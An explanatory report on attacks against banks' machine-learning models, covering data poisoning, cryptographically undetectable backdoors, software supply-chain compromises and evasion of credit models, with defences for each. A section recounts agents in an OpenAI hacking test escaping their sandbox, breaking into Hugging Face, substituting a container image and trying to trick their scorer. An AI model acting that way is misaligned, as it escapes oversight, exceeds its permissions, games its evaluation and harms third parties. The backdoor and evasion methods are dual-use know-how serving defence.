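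Membership inference is only one way to learn about the records from that model. Kiribuchi and colleagues also list attacks that recover a missing detail about a person, general properties of the dataset, or parts of the records themselves. For example, an attacker might learn what share of the bank's borrowers are self-employed, which isn't personal data but would interest a competitor. Poisoning can make this worse, since Kawamoto and colleagues list it as a cause of training data leakage. In a jointly trained model, the exposed records could belong to another bank.

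The bank can reduce the damage by sending less information. In the data that Paladini and colleagues used, hashes replaced customers' personal details. A hash is a code computed from the original value, and each customer keeps the same code, so the builder can still see which payments belong together. This protection is incomplete if the hashing method is known and uses no secret key, because anyone with a list of account numbers could hash each one and look for matches. The bank could also require the firm to train the model on the bank's own computers, which leaves fewer copies of the data to control but gives the firm's staff access to the bank's systems.

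To detect a leak, the bank can add a few fictitious borrowers whose email addresses appear nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses suggests that somebody has passed on or stolen the file. This method wouldn't reveal that the firm had trained another lender's model using the file, because training requires no contact with borrowers.

### What each defence misses

Checking the source means finding out where each record came from and who has changed it. The bank might ask the bureau to match a sample of loans to the lenders' accounts, which would expose many invented loans, though a small sample may contain none. If the bank draws 500 records at random from the 100,201 in the example, it should expect to find one of the 201 false loans. Sampling by segment works far better, because half of the loans in the affected segment are false. Neither method finds defaults that a provider left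 out, and a genuine source can supply misleading records, as when a criminal makes real payments at his own shop. Text from the web may have no accountable source to ask.

Outlier tests look for records that are unlike the rest. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) presents an early defence of this general kind for linear regression, tested on loan assessment among other cases. It removes records that fit the model badly, and the paper proves an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do once the defence is in place. But the broker's 201 false loans would resemble the segment's 160 genuine repaid ones, and a good forger would copy them closely. Paladini and colleagues make the same objection about fraud, where the attacker imitates the victim's normal payments. In their tests, an existing anomaly-detection defence brought no significant improvement and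 sometimes made the fraud detector slightly worse.

Filtering also has to be nearly perfect when the attacker needs few records. A filter that removed 90 percent of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250, as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the harmful rule in ordinary prose, which would be harder to spot than imitation conversations, also worked much better.

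Comparing new data with trusted data is the strongest check in the loan example. If the bank knows from its own records that the segment's default rate is about 20 percent, a fall to 9.5 percent among 200 loans is very unlikely to be chance. The comparison is much weaker in small segments. In a segment with 20 loans and 4 defaults, an attacker can bring the rate down to 5 percent by relabeling only 3 of the defaults. When the true rate is 20 percent, a segment of 20 loans will have one default or none by chance about 7 percent of the time. A bank with 500 such segments would therefore see around 35 false alarms if it flagged every rate of 5 percent or lower.

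The bank may also lack trusted data where it most needs it, since banks often buy outside records because they have few of their own. A real change, such as a recovery in one industry, can look the same as poisoning until more loans have been repaid or defaulted.

Another option is to train the model on examples of the attack. Paladini and colleagues added correctly labelled artificial frauds that imitated customers' normal behaviour. When the attacker had limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely and otherwise usually reduced the average amount stolen by 32 to 96 percent. False alarms rose by 13 to 83 percent, depending on the model, and one of the six detectors improved less and in some cases did worse. The method also assumes that the bank has a clean initial dataset and a rough idea of how the attacker will behave. A bank that has just bought its first records from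 an outside provider may have neither.

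## What can an outside model builder hide in a model?

An outside builder runs the training itself, so it can tamper with the model without sneaking false records into the training data. It can add components that have nothing to do with the loan records, or choose the supposedly random numbers that training starts from, and the bank sees only the finished file.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a malicious company called Snoogle. The classifier decides based on a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount. Snoogle could deliver an accurate model and then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each paying applicant which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves her. An applicant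 who requests €20,013 instead of €20,000 hasn't lied, so the bank won't catch her by checking her payslips.

### What makes a backdoor undetectable

In the paper's definition, a backdoor consists of a training procedure and an activation procedure. The training procedure produces a model and a secret key. The activation procedure uses the key to change an application very slightly so that it gets the opposite decision.

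The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. For a test *A* that outputs 1 when a model looks suspicious, this means

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le \varepsilon(n)$$

Here *h* is the honest model, *h̃* is the backdoored one, and ε(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n* as the size of the secret, *n*, grows. A test that flags 30 percent of backdoored models can't distinguish them from honest ones if it also flags 30 percent of those. "Efficient" excludes tests whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, such as trying every possible key.

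The guarantee also depends on what the bank can examine. The bank cannot detect a black-box undetectable backdoor with any test applications it submits, and it cannot detect a white-box undetectable one even if it also inspects every weight. Here, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the inspector's access to the model, not the attacker's.

### Why test applications don't find the trigger

If the trigger is a fixed pattern of 40 bits (zeros and ones) and the bank tests the model on random inputs, each test has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of matching the pattern, or about one in 1.1 trillion. A million tests would have about a one in 1.1 million chance of producing a match. The bank would need about 760 billion tests for an even chance of at least one match.

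A bank that knew which 40 bits mattered could try every combination in about 13 days, at a million tests a second. With 80 bits, the search would take about 38 billion years.

The builder can choose a combination of details that almost never occurs in real applications, so the bank is unlikely to come across it by chance, even though applications aren't random strings of bits. If an application did happen to match, the result would look like one of the ordinary wrong predictions that every credit model makes.

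If a bank tests a model on a million randomly drawn applications and finds no failures, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million for applications drawn in the same way. This bound doesn't apply to applications from Snoogle's customers, which aren't random draws because those customers have paid to learn the pattern.

### A backdoor made from digital signatures

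The simplest backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe makes the model check *n* secret yes-or-no conditions on the input. An ordinary input meets all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the builder can make an input meet them by changing about *n* of its entries. However, anyone who reads the model can also find and use the conditions.

Digital signatures solve this problem for the builder. A signature scheme has a private key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Someone who has only the public key can't forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. Snoogle puts the public key and the checking procedure into the classifier, and keeps the private key. The model then works as follows:

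$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this example, *w* is most of the application, *y* is a single bit that stands for "approve" or "refuse", and σ is a set of unimportant digits with room for a signature. For a paying customer, Snoogle sets *y* to "approve", signs the result and tells her which digits to enter. For everyone else, the model gives the same answer as the honest model.

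This construction works with any type of model. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as does much of modern cryptography. Snoogle doesn't need the training data to add the backdoor, so an intruder who gained access to the model file after training could add one too.

Under that assumption, a bank that can only submit applications has no practical way to find a single one for which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. Inspecting the model file doesn't help the bank find one either, but it may reveal a signature check, which a supplier would struggle to explain. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a neural network of about four layers, where they would look less out of place, but the researchers don't prove that an inspector would miss them.

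The scheme also protects Snoogle's business. A customer who has bought one signature can't make another for a friend.

Training the model further on the bank's own loans doesn't remove the backdoor. The signature check always fails on ordinary applications, so its weights don't affect the error and training leaves them unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a builder can also freeze an entire neural network by combining three copies of it and taking their majority vote. Changing any single weight then alters at most one of the three votes, so the result stays the same, every derivative in the training formula is zero, and training never changes the model. A bank that tried to retrain such a model would notice that nothing happened, which is a warning sign.

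The attack is limited on a short loan form because the signature has to fit in the applicant's entries. If a form has 20 numerical fields and an applicant can alter four bits of each without attracting attention, she has 80 bits for the signature, while common signatures are several hundred bits long. Snoogle would have to use a shorter secret pattern, which customers could copy. A model that also reads scanned documents or free text gives the builder far more room.

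### A backdoor in the random numbers

To survive white-box inspection, the builder has to hide the key in something that looks random anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues do this for random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The builder draws random vectors *gᵢ* and random shifts *bᵢ*, uses them to turn each application *x* into a list of cosines, and learns only the final weights *wᵢ* from past loans:

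$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An honest builder draws the *gᵢ* from the ordinary bell curve. A dishonest one picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *gᵢ* so that ⟨*gᵢ*, *s*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. When a customer adds *s* to her application, the angle inside every cosine shifts by an odd number of half turns, so the cosine changes sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, and cos(2π × 3.6) is about −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision reverses.

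The builder tampers only with the random numbers used in training. It trains on exactly the records the bank supplied and follows the agreed procedure for learning the weights, so a bank that checked only the data and the code would find nothing wrong. The bank couldn't expose the tampering by repeating the training with its own random numbers either, because two honest runs also produce different weights.

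The bank could close this gap by supplying the random numbers itself, or by generating them jointly with the builder, and then requiring proof that the builder used them. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this suits a client buying only computing power. A bank that hires a firm for its expertise often has no agreed procedure to check the work against.

The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Cryptographers already rely on similar assumptions to protect data against those computers. A related construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster of nodes in a random graph. Neither result covers deep networks or decision trees. It is also unknown whether these backdoors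 would survive further training, which most neural networks go through after their random start.

The random-feature backdoor is also hard to build a business on, because a customer can subtract her original application from the cleaned version to obtain *s*, and then use it for anyone. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds a more damaging criticism, that someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the ones the key provides. The inspector still can't tell whether the builder cheated, but the builder gains less from cheating than the 2022 paper suggests.

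### What the 2026 result adds

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove a white-box result for networks of many layers under three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a random matrix that outputs fewer values than it takes in and stays fixed during training. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that they map different values to different outputs. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

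The builder chooses a secret list *z* of plus and minus ones, then draws the first layer's matrix, **A**, so that **A***z* is almost zero. Because **A**(*x* + *z*) = **A***x* + **A***z*, every later layer receives nearly the same values for *x* + *z* as for *x*. Unlike the 2022 backdoors, which change the model's decision, this one hides a change in the input. Someone who knows *z* could change many details of a record according to the secret pattern and keep its original output.

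Under the 2022 white-box guarantee, no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing, provided that the lattice problems are hard. The 2026 guarantee needs no such assumption and applies to every test, however much computing power it uses. If the first layer turns *n* values into *m*, no test can beat guessing by more than roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues need a cryptographic assumption only to show that nobody else can find similar pairs of inputs.

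However, √(*m*/*n*) shrinks slowly. Reducing 10,000 values to 100 gives 0.1, so a test might still do somewhat better than guessing, and the paper describes an efficient test with an advantage of about that size. The 2022 bound falls much faster as the secret grows. A bank with ordinary computers could therefore have a slightly better chance of detecting the 2026 backdoor than the 2022 one, even though the 2026 backdoor's guarantee holds against unlimited computing power.

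| | Signature backdoor (2022) | Random-feature backdoor (2022) | Deep-network backdoor (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any, if the input has room for a signature | One hidden layer of random features | Many layers, with a fixed random first layer and distance-preserving later layers |
| What the key does | Sets the decision | Flips the decision | Keeps the output almost the same when the input changes |
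| What the bank can examine in vain | Answers to test inputs | Answers, weights and training data | Answers and weights, apart from a small statistical difference |
| Assumption behind undetectability | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard | None |

The 2026 theorem doesn't cover an ordinary loan classifier, because the classifier has to reduce many values to a single score or a yes-or-no answer, and a layer that does so can't preserve distances. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore ran their demonstration on an embedding model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare pictures. A bank might use such a model to match identity photographs or documents.

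The demonstration used small pictures of clothing, and its first layer reduced 784 values to 256. The square root of 256/784 is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little at this size, and the paper leaves an exact calculation to future work. In separate tests of the builder's advantage in finding matching inputs, the secret list brought a single layer's output 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best result from three search algorithms that didn't have the list.

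A builder could also use a hidden key honestly, to prove that it trained a model someone else claims to own. Finding such a key would therefore not prove that the builder meant to cheat the bank.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* suggests defending against backdoors by adding random noise to each application and averaging the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change the backdoor makes, the trigger stops working. But the noise also makes the model less accurate, and a builder who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a trigger that still works.

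Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another weakness of averaging over similar applications: the builder can corrupt the model's answers for every application close to a chosen one, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. Their defence does not rely on the answers for those nearby applications, and it removes the corruption without anyone having to detect it.

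Suppose the true risk of default rises in a straight line with debt, and an applicant who owes €30,000 has put a trigger on her form. The bank runs the model on applicants who owe €10,000 and €20,000 instead of on her, and gets risks of 4 and 6 percent. Extending the line gives a risk of 8 percent for her, even if the model would have returned 1 percent for the form with the trigger.

The full method does this with many fields at once. It picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the real one, chosen so that each is a typical random case by itself. A builder can't corrupt many typical cases without lowering the model's measured accuracy, so the model's answers for both are probably uncorrupted. The bank repeats the process and takes the median of the results. Since this requires only black-box access, a bank could use it even on a model that a vendor hosts.

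The guarantee holds even if the builder is dishonest, but it relies on strong assumptions about the world that would be hard to satisfy with credit data.

- **The shape of the relationship.** The basic method needs true labels that lie very close to a straight-line function of the inputs. To guarantee an answer within δ when there are *n* fields, the labels and the model must be within δ/(20*n*) of that line in most cases. With 20 fields and a tolerance of one percentage point, this is 0.0025 of a percentage point. Loan outcomes are nowhere near that close, because each borrower either repays or defaults, and two with identical details can do different things. A second version allows random noise in the labels, but the noise has to be independent of the inputs. In lending, outcomes are much less predictable for a borrower with a 40 percent risk than for one with a 2 percent risk.
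- **The spread of the inputs.** The proofs assume that every possible input within the allowed range is equally likely. Applicants' details are closely related, so evenly spread inputs would include 19-year-olds with 30 years in the same job. A dishonest model could answer nonsense for such people at no cost to its accuracy on real applicants, and the defence would then rely on the nonsense.

Another version of the defence covers what the paper calls Fourier-heavy functions, which include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on a few yes-or-no facts. A simple lending rule could have this form if the bank divided income and debt into bands, but the assumption that inputs are evenly spread would still fail.

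A further practical objection is that if risk really were a linear function of 20 fields, the bank could fit the model itself from a modest number of its own loans and wouldn't need the outside firm. Even if risk isn't linear, the bank could use a simple model of its own as a check, by reviewing applicants whom the firm's model approves but the simple model scores as very risky. This would expose a backdoor if customers used it for hopeless applications, but it would probably miss the applicant at 5.2 percent who needs only a small reduction to fall below the 5 percent threshold.

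### Experiments on tables of data

A builder can also plant a much cruder backdoor by poisoning its own copy of the training data. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* on four datasets, one of them about loans. Their assumed attacker could change training records but didn't know the model's design, so a real builder would have more power.

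Poisoning 3 percent of the training records with a trigger in a single field made the attack succeed almost every time in all but one combination of model and dataset. Accuracy on normal records hardly changed. This first trigger used a value outside the field's normal range, which anyone inspecting the data could spot.

Pleiter and colleagues then used a combination of normal values in three fields that appeared in no clean record. When they used each field's most common value, 3 percent or less of the records was again enough in most cases. With extreme but still valid values, 0.4 percent or less (at most 400 of the 100,000 loans) was enough in nearly all cases. The attack also succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in most experiments that left every label unchanged.

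On the loan data, even the untampered models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A bank that saw a model with that accuracy approve one bad applicant would have little reason to suspect the builder.

The attack also worked on XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Lenders often prefer decision trees to neural networks because they find them easier to explain to regulators. The white-box theorems don't cover trees, so for XGBoost the experiments give a bank more reason to worry than the proofs do. *CatBack* also targeted XGBoost, using a trigger designed on a neural network called TabNet. Designing the trigger on a different model helps attackers who, unlike the builder, don't know which model the bank will use.

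Spectral Signatures, which looks for training records that leave unusual traces inside the finished model, was the most successful of the three defences that Pleiter and colleagues tried. An attacker who adapted to it could still evade it in most cases. It also has to examine the poisoned records, which a dishonest builder would have no reason to hand over. The bank could run it on its own copy of the data, but that copy is clean, so it would find nothing.

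None of these works documents a backdoor in a financial firm's model. Snoogle is fictional, the theorems establish what a builder could do, and the experiments used research datasets, so the works don't show how often builders try to plant one. A lack of reported cases would be weak reassurance, because a loan approved through a backdoor and never repaid looks like any other bad loan. But a builder that sold approvals would have to trust every customer to keep quiet, and a bank might hear about the scheme from one of them long before it found anything in the model.

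## How can a model or its software be compromised before it reaches the bank?

An honest builder can still deliver a compromised model. The outside firm that builds the loan classifier relies on software that other people wrote, and a firm that builds a chatbot may start from a base model it downloaded from a public website. An outsider who alters the software or the base model can harm the bank without having any contact with it, and the builder may be as unaware of the change as the bank is.

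An outsider might alter the model to misjudge certain applicants, as a malicious builder could, or alter the surrounding software to steal passwords. Testing the model on old loans would not reveal the theft, because the scores would stay correct.

### The route to the bank

Developers usually get base models from a public repository and software libraries from a package index, a public catalogue of ready-made code. The firm's build system then fetches the libraries, runs tests and packages the model for delivery. It does this automatically, so it often stores the passwords it needs.

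| Step | What an outsider could replace or alter | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Base model on a public repository | The weights or the code published with them; he could also set up a lookalike under a similar name | The base model's supplier, by comparing the public file with its own; the repository's operator |
| Libraries from a package index | A new version of a library, published from a stolen account | The library's maintainers, the index's operator, security firms |
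| The firm's build system | The training code, the finished model, the stored passwords | The firm, from its logs or by repeating the build elsewhere |
| Delivery to the bank | The model file in transit | The bank, if it can check the file against the firm's original |
| The bank's own platform | The stored model, or the bank's internal copies of libraries | The bank's security staff, by comparing stored files with the approved ones |

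The bank can run its own checks only at the last two steps. Before that, it depends on other organisations to notice a change and report it.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run a program when someone opens them. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has long saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. One kind of instruction calls a named function. Ordinary files use it for tasks such as creating an empty table to hold the weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands. These commands run while the file is loading, with the permissions of whoever opened it. The attacker may leave the weights unchanged, so that the model then works normally.

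Safetensors, a newer format, has no such instruction. The file contains only a header, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. Recent versions of PyTorch also reduce the danger of pickle files by blocking calls to functions outside an approved list by default, although users can turn this off.

Storing a model's weights in a safer format doesn't remove a backdoor in them or protect against a malicious script supplied with them. Running the model also requires code that describes how the weights fit together, and some repositories supply it as a separate script. By May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer had found a Hugging Face repository that imitated a small open-source privacy tool from OpenAI. The repository's script downloaded information-stealing malware onto any Windows computer that ran it.

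### Compromised packages in 2026

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets software send requests to language models from many suppliers. Such software needs access keys for those suppliers, which makes it a good target for credential theft.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack on two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, to the 19 March compromise of Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, this gave the attackers the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. They published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, and two malicious versions of Telnyx followed on 27 March.

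PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malware in LiteLLM that ran on installation and sent credentials and files to a remote server. A developer who installed the package but never used it could therefore have had passwords stolen.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, gives about 40 minutes. Snyk's times, from 10:39 to about 13:38 UTC, imply about three hours. Snyk puts LiteLLM's usual downloads at roughly 3.4 million a day. At an even rate, that is about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 420,000 in three hours. Neither number is a count of victims, because some downloads would have been of older versions and one company's build system may download the same package many times.

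OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the attack reached over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These figures don't show that any bank was harmed, but they don't rule it out, since a thief can use a stolen password months later and the bank may never connect the theft with a compromised software library.

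Attackers compromised other machine learning packages in the following weeks. On 30 April they published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, after taking over its publisher's account. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* describes code that collected developers' credentials and published more infected packages, so a victim who maintained other libraries could spread the attack.

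On 11 May the security firm Aikido Security discovered a campaign affecting more than 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, and two on PyPI, including the official Python package for using Mistral's language models. The malware ran when a program loaded the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the campaign reports that LiteLLM users were not at risk, because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the package. A bank's supplier can likewise reduce its exposure by removing libraries it doesn't need.

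### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public repository where organisations publish models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with computer tools) broke into it while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were supposed to have no open access to the internet. They reached it through a flaw in a package mirror, an internal server that stores copies of outside software so that the test computers don't have to download it from the internet.

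On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format that can refer to data in another file. When Hugging Face's server opened the dataset, it followed the reference to one of its own files and returned the contents, including credentials. This first step ran no commands, so a scan that looked only for executable code could have missed it.

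By 13 July the agents had also run code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They changed a private repository and made its build system run a program that contacted an outside address. OpenAI reports that this change never became part of a release.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company had also checked its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean, but it was still assessing the effect on customers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) summarises the company's later account, in which the agents had accessed five customer datasets that appeared to relate to tests of hacking ability. None of these findings shows harm to a bank.

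Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main purpose seemed to be to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, which may partly explain why the damage was limited.

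A criminal with the same access might have tried to alter software or models that banks download. Dubach points out that the agents had obtained write as well as read permission. The incident therefore doesn't show whether Hugging Face would have stopped someone from replacing a popular model. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days after the agents first reached its production servers, so a bank that downloaded a model in between would have had no public warning.

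The agents also attacked OpenAI's package mirror from the inside. Starting on 9 July, they made it store their own container image under the name of a trusted one, so a later request for the trusted image could have returned theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the substitute. A bank that keeps internal copies of outside software could face the same attack, and its staff would have little reason to distrust a file from the bank's own server.

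OpenAI could have stopped the activity earlier. An alert on 27 June led its staff to agents that were misusing the mirror, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

### Stolen tokens and suppliers' suppliers

In both the LiteLLM and Hugging Face incidents, the attackers used credentials that someone else had exposed. JPMorganChase's chief information security officer had warned suppliers about this danger more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). The letter was about software that suppliers run on their own servers and connect to a bank's internal systems. These connections often rely on access tokens, strings of characters that let one program use another without a person logging in.

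Suppose the outside firm hosts the loan classifier and has a token for reading new applications from the bank's database. Anyone who copies the token can read them too, and the bank's logs will show the firm's usual account. The bank might still notice a download that is unusually large or happens at an odd hour. Opet gives the example of an AI calendar service with read-only access to a company's email. An attacker who compromises the service can't alter messages through it but can read confidential ones.

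Opet also warned of opaque dependencies on fourth parties, the suppliers' own suppliers, with which the bank has no contract. If the firm used LiteLLM, the bank would be exposed to LiteLLM through the firm, and to Trivy, the scanner LiteLLM's makers run, through LiteLLM. A careful bank might ask the firm which libraries it uses, but it probably wouldn't ask which scanners those libraries' makers run.

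Opet wrote that JPMorganChase's suppliers had suffered a number of incidents over the previous three years, and that the bank had cut off some compromised suppliers while it dealt with the incidents. He didn't say how many there were, name the suppliers, report any losses or describe a tampered model. He was also a customer pressing suppliers to spend more on security. The letter is good evidence of what worries a large bank, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

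One remedy he mentioned is for customers to host the software themselves. The bank then doesn't have to give the supplier a token, but it has to install the supplier's software and libraries on its own computers, where malware like that in LiteLLM could find the bank's passwords instead of the supplier's.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

The simplest way to check a delivered model is to compare hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight in the model produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the bank's hash of the classifier matches the firm's, the bank has the file that the firm hashed.

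The hash has to reach the bank by a separate route from the model or software it verifies, as with the checksum on the credit bureau's file. Otherwise, an intruder could replace both. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed SHA-256 hashes for the releases its team had checked.

With a digital signature, the bank needs only the firm's public key, which it can obtain once and use for every later delivery. A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, settings and code. The firm can hash each file, list the file names and hashes, and sign the list with its private key. The bank recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, which reveals any change to the listed files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a tool that signs models this way.

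A valid signature shows that someone with the firm's private key released these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, since Snoogle could sign its own backdoored classifier. It also doesn't show that the firm's computers were secure. If an intruder alters the classifier in the build system before signing, the firm will sign the altered version. Checking which account published a package has the same weakness, because the attackers who published the malicious versions of LiteLLM had the project's credentials.

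A provenance record covers some of the earlier steps. For example, the build system could sign a statement that gives the classifier's hash and identifies the training code version, data file and base model used to produce it. A thief who had only a stolen publishing token could upload a file but couldn't produce this statement for it. This protects the bank only if it rejects files that come without a signed statement. An intruder who controlled the build system could still produce a false statement.

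A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For the loan classifier, it would give the origin and hash of each training file, the version of each library and any base model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now also have fields for models and datasets. A bank that held such lists in March 2026 could have searched them for the two malicious versions of LiteLLM instead of writing to every supplier.

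The supplier has to keep the list accurate, and a list that covers only the finished product will omit the tools used to make it. Trivy, for example, runs in a build system and may not be in what the customer receives.

Before loading a model, the bank can scan its files for dangerous instructions without running them. A scan can find a suspicious function call in a pickle file, but it can't detect a backdoor in millions of weights. The scanner may also read a file differently from the program that later opens it. PyPI found that uv, a popular installer, unpacked some ZIP archives differently from many other installers, so someone could have inspected one set of files and installed another. PyPI had no evidence that anyone had exploited this through its index, and it now rejects such archives. Because scans can miss things, it is safer to open a new model first on an isolated computer with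 no stored passwords or internet connection.

The availability of these tools doesn't show that banks use them for models. Opet asked suppliers for "continuous, demonstrable evidence" that their controls work, but didn't mention signatures or bills of materials. A large bank could demand both. JPMorganChase already sets minimum controls for its suppliers, and its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) lists that year's changes to them. A small lender has less bargaining power to get the same records from a large supplier.

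Waiting before installing new versions also helps, and a small lender can do it without a supplier's cooperation. PyPI blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM within about three hours, by the longer estimate, so anyone who waited a day would have avoided them. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime.

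## What can borrowers, customers and other users do to a model in operation?

A loan applicant controls what she enters in the form but has no access to the training data, the model file or the software that runs it. Someone with a stolen card chooses which payments to attempt, and bank staff can often submit as many trial applications as they like. Using only the model's inputs and outputs, these people can attempt evasion, model extraction and membership inference. These attacks don't change the model, but users can also poison it when a bank retrains it on their behaviour.

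### The cheapest permitted change

Much of the early research on evasion used pictures. An attacker can alter any pixel slightly and still have a picture, but changes to a loan record are more restricted. The applicant can't change her age or the defaults on her credit file, and other fields have to agree with each other. For example, a loan of €10,000 over 36 months at 1 percent a month has an instalment of €332.14. If an attacker lowers the amount to €9,900 and leaves the instalment alone, the record is invalid, and the lender's software can reject it before it reaches the model. Some changes also require money or time.

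The attacker therefore looks for the cheapest permitted change that alters the decision:

$$\min_{x'}\; c(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')<t,\quad x'\in V,\quad x'_i=x_i\ \text{for every fixed field } i$$

Here *x* is the original application, *x′* the altered one and *c* the cost of the change. The model's estimated risk is *f*, the bank's threshold is *t*, and *V* is the set of valid records.

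The applicant at 5.2 percent needs to get below 5 percent. Many credit models are logistic, meaning they add up weighted fields and convert the total into a probability. The total is called the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). Hers is −2.903 and the threshold's is −2.944, so she needs to lower hers by slightly more than 0.041. With invented weights, her options might look like this.

| Change | Effect on log-odds | New risk | Cost to her | Can the bank check? |
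|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay €2,500 of debt | −0.050 | 4.96% | €2,500 | Yes, with the credit bureau |
| Overstate her income by €200 a month | −0.060 | 4.91% | Nothing, unless the bank finds out | Yes, from payslips |
| Give the loan's purpose as "home improvement" instead of "other" | −0.045 | 4.98% | Nothing | Hardly |

Changing the purpose is the obvious choice.

Fraud detectors often use totals and averages computed from many payments, so a thief who picks the amount of one payment also changes the card's weekly total. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (Melo et al., 2023) carries each change through to the computed features when training a model to resist attacks.

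### Tests on credit and fraud models

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) tested a model that BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg used to decide whether customers could overdraw their accounts. The model had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. An attacker could change 16 of its 46 features. An existing attack that ignored the bank's rules reversed the decision in 75 percent of cases, but its real success rate was zero because every altered record was invalid.

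The researchers' own attack searched for changes that fooled the model, obeyed the rules and obtained a large overdraft. It succeeded for 8.45 percent of the real overdrafts it started from. The attacker needed to know the features, which an ordinary customer wouldn't, but didn't need the model's parameters. Bank staff reviewed only the requests that the model rejected, so a successful evasion would also have avoided human review. After retraining on the altered records, the model resisted the same attack under similar conditions.

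Attacks that work perfectly in a laboratory can do much worse on a live system. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 1,000 German loan applications and altered the 82 risky ones that it had correctly caught in testing. The model then accepted all 82, although the attack did not change age, credit history, personal status or guarantors. One application needed only one change, from a current account with a small balance to no current account. This cut its estimated risk from 27.5 to 12.7 percent, but the applicant's own bank would notice the change immediately.

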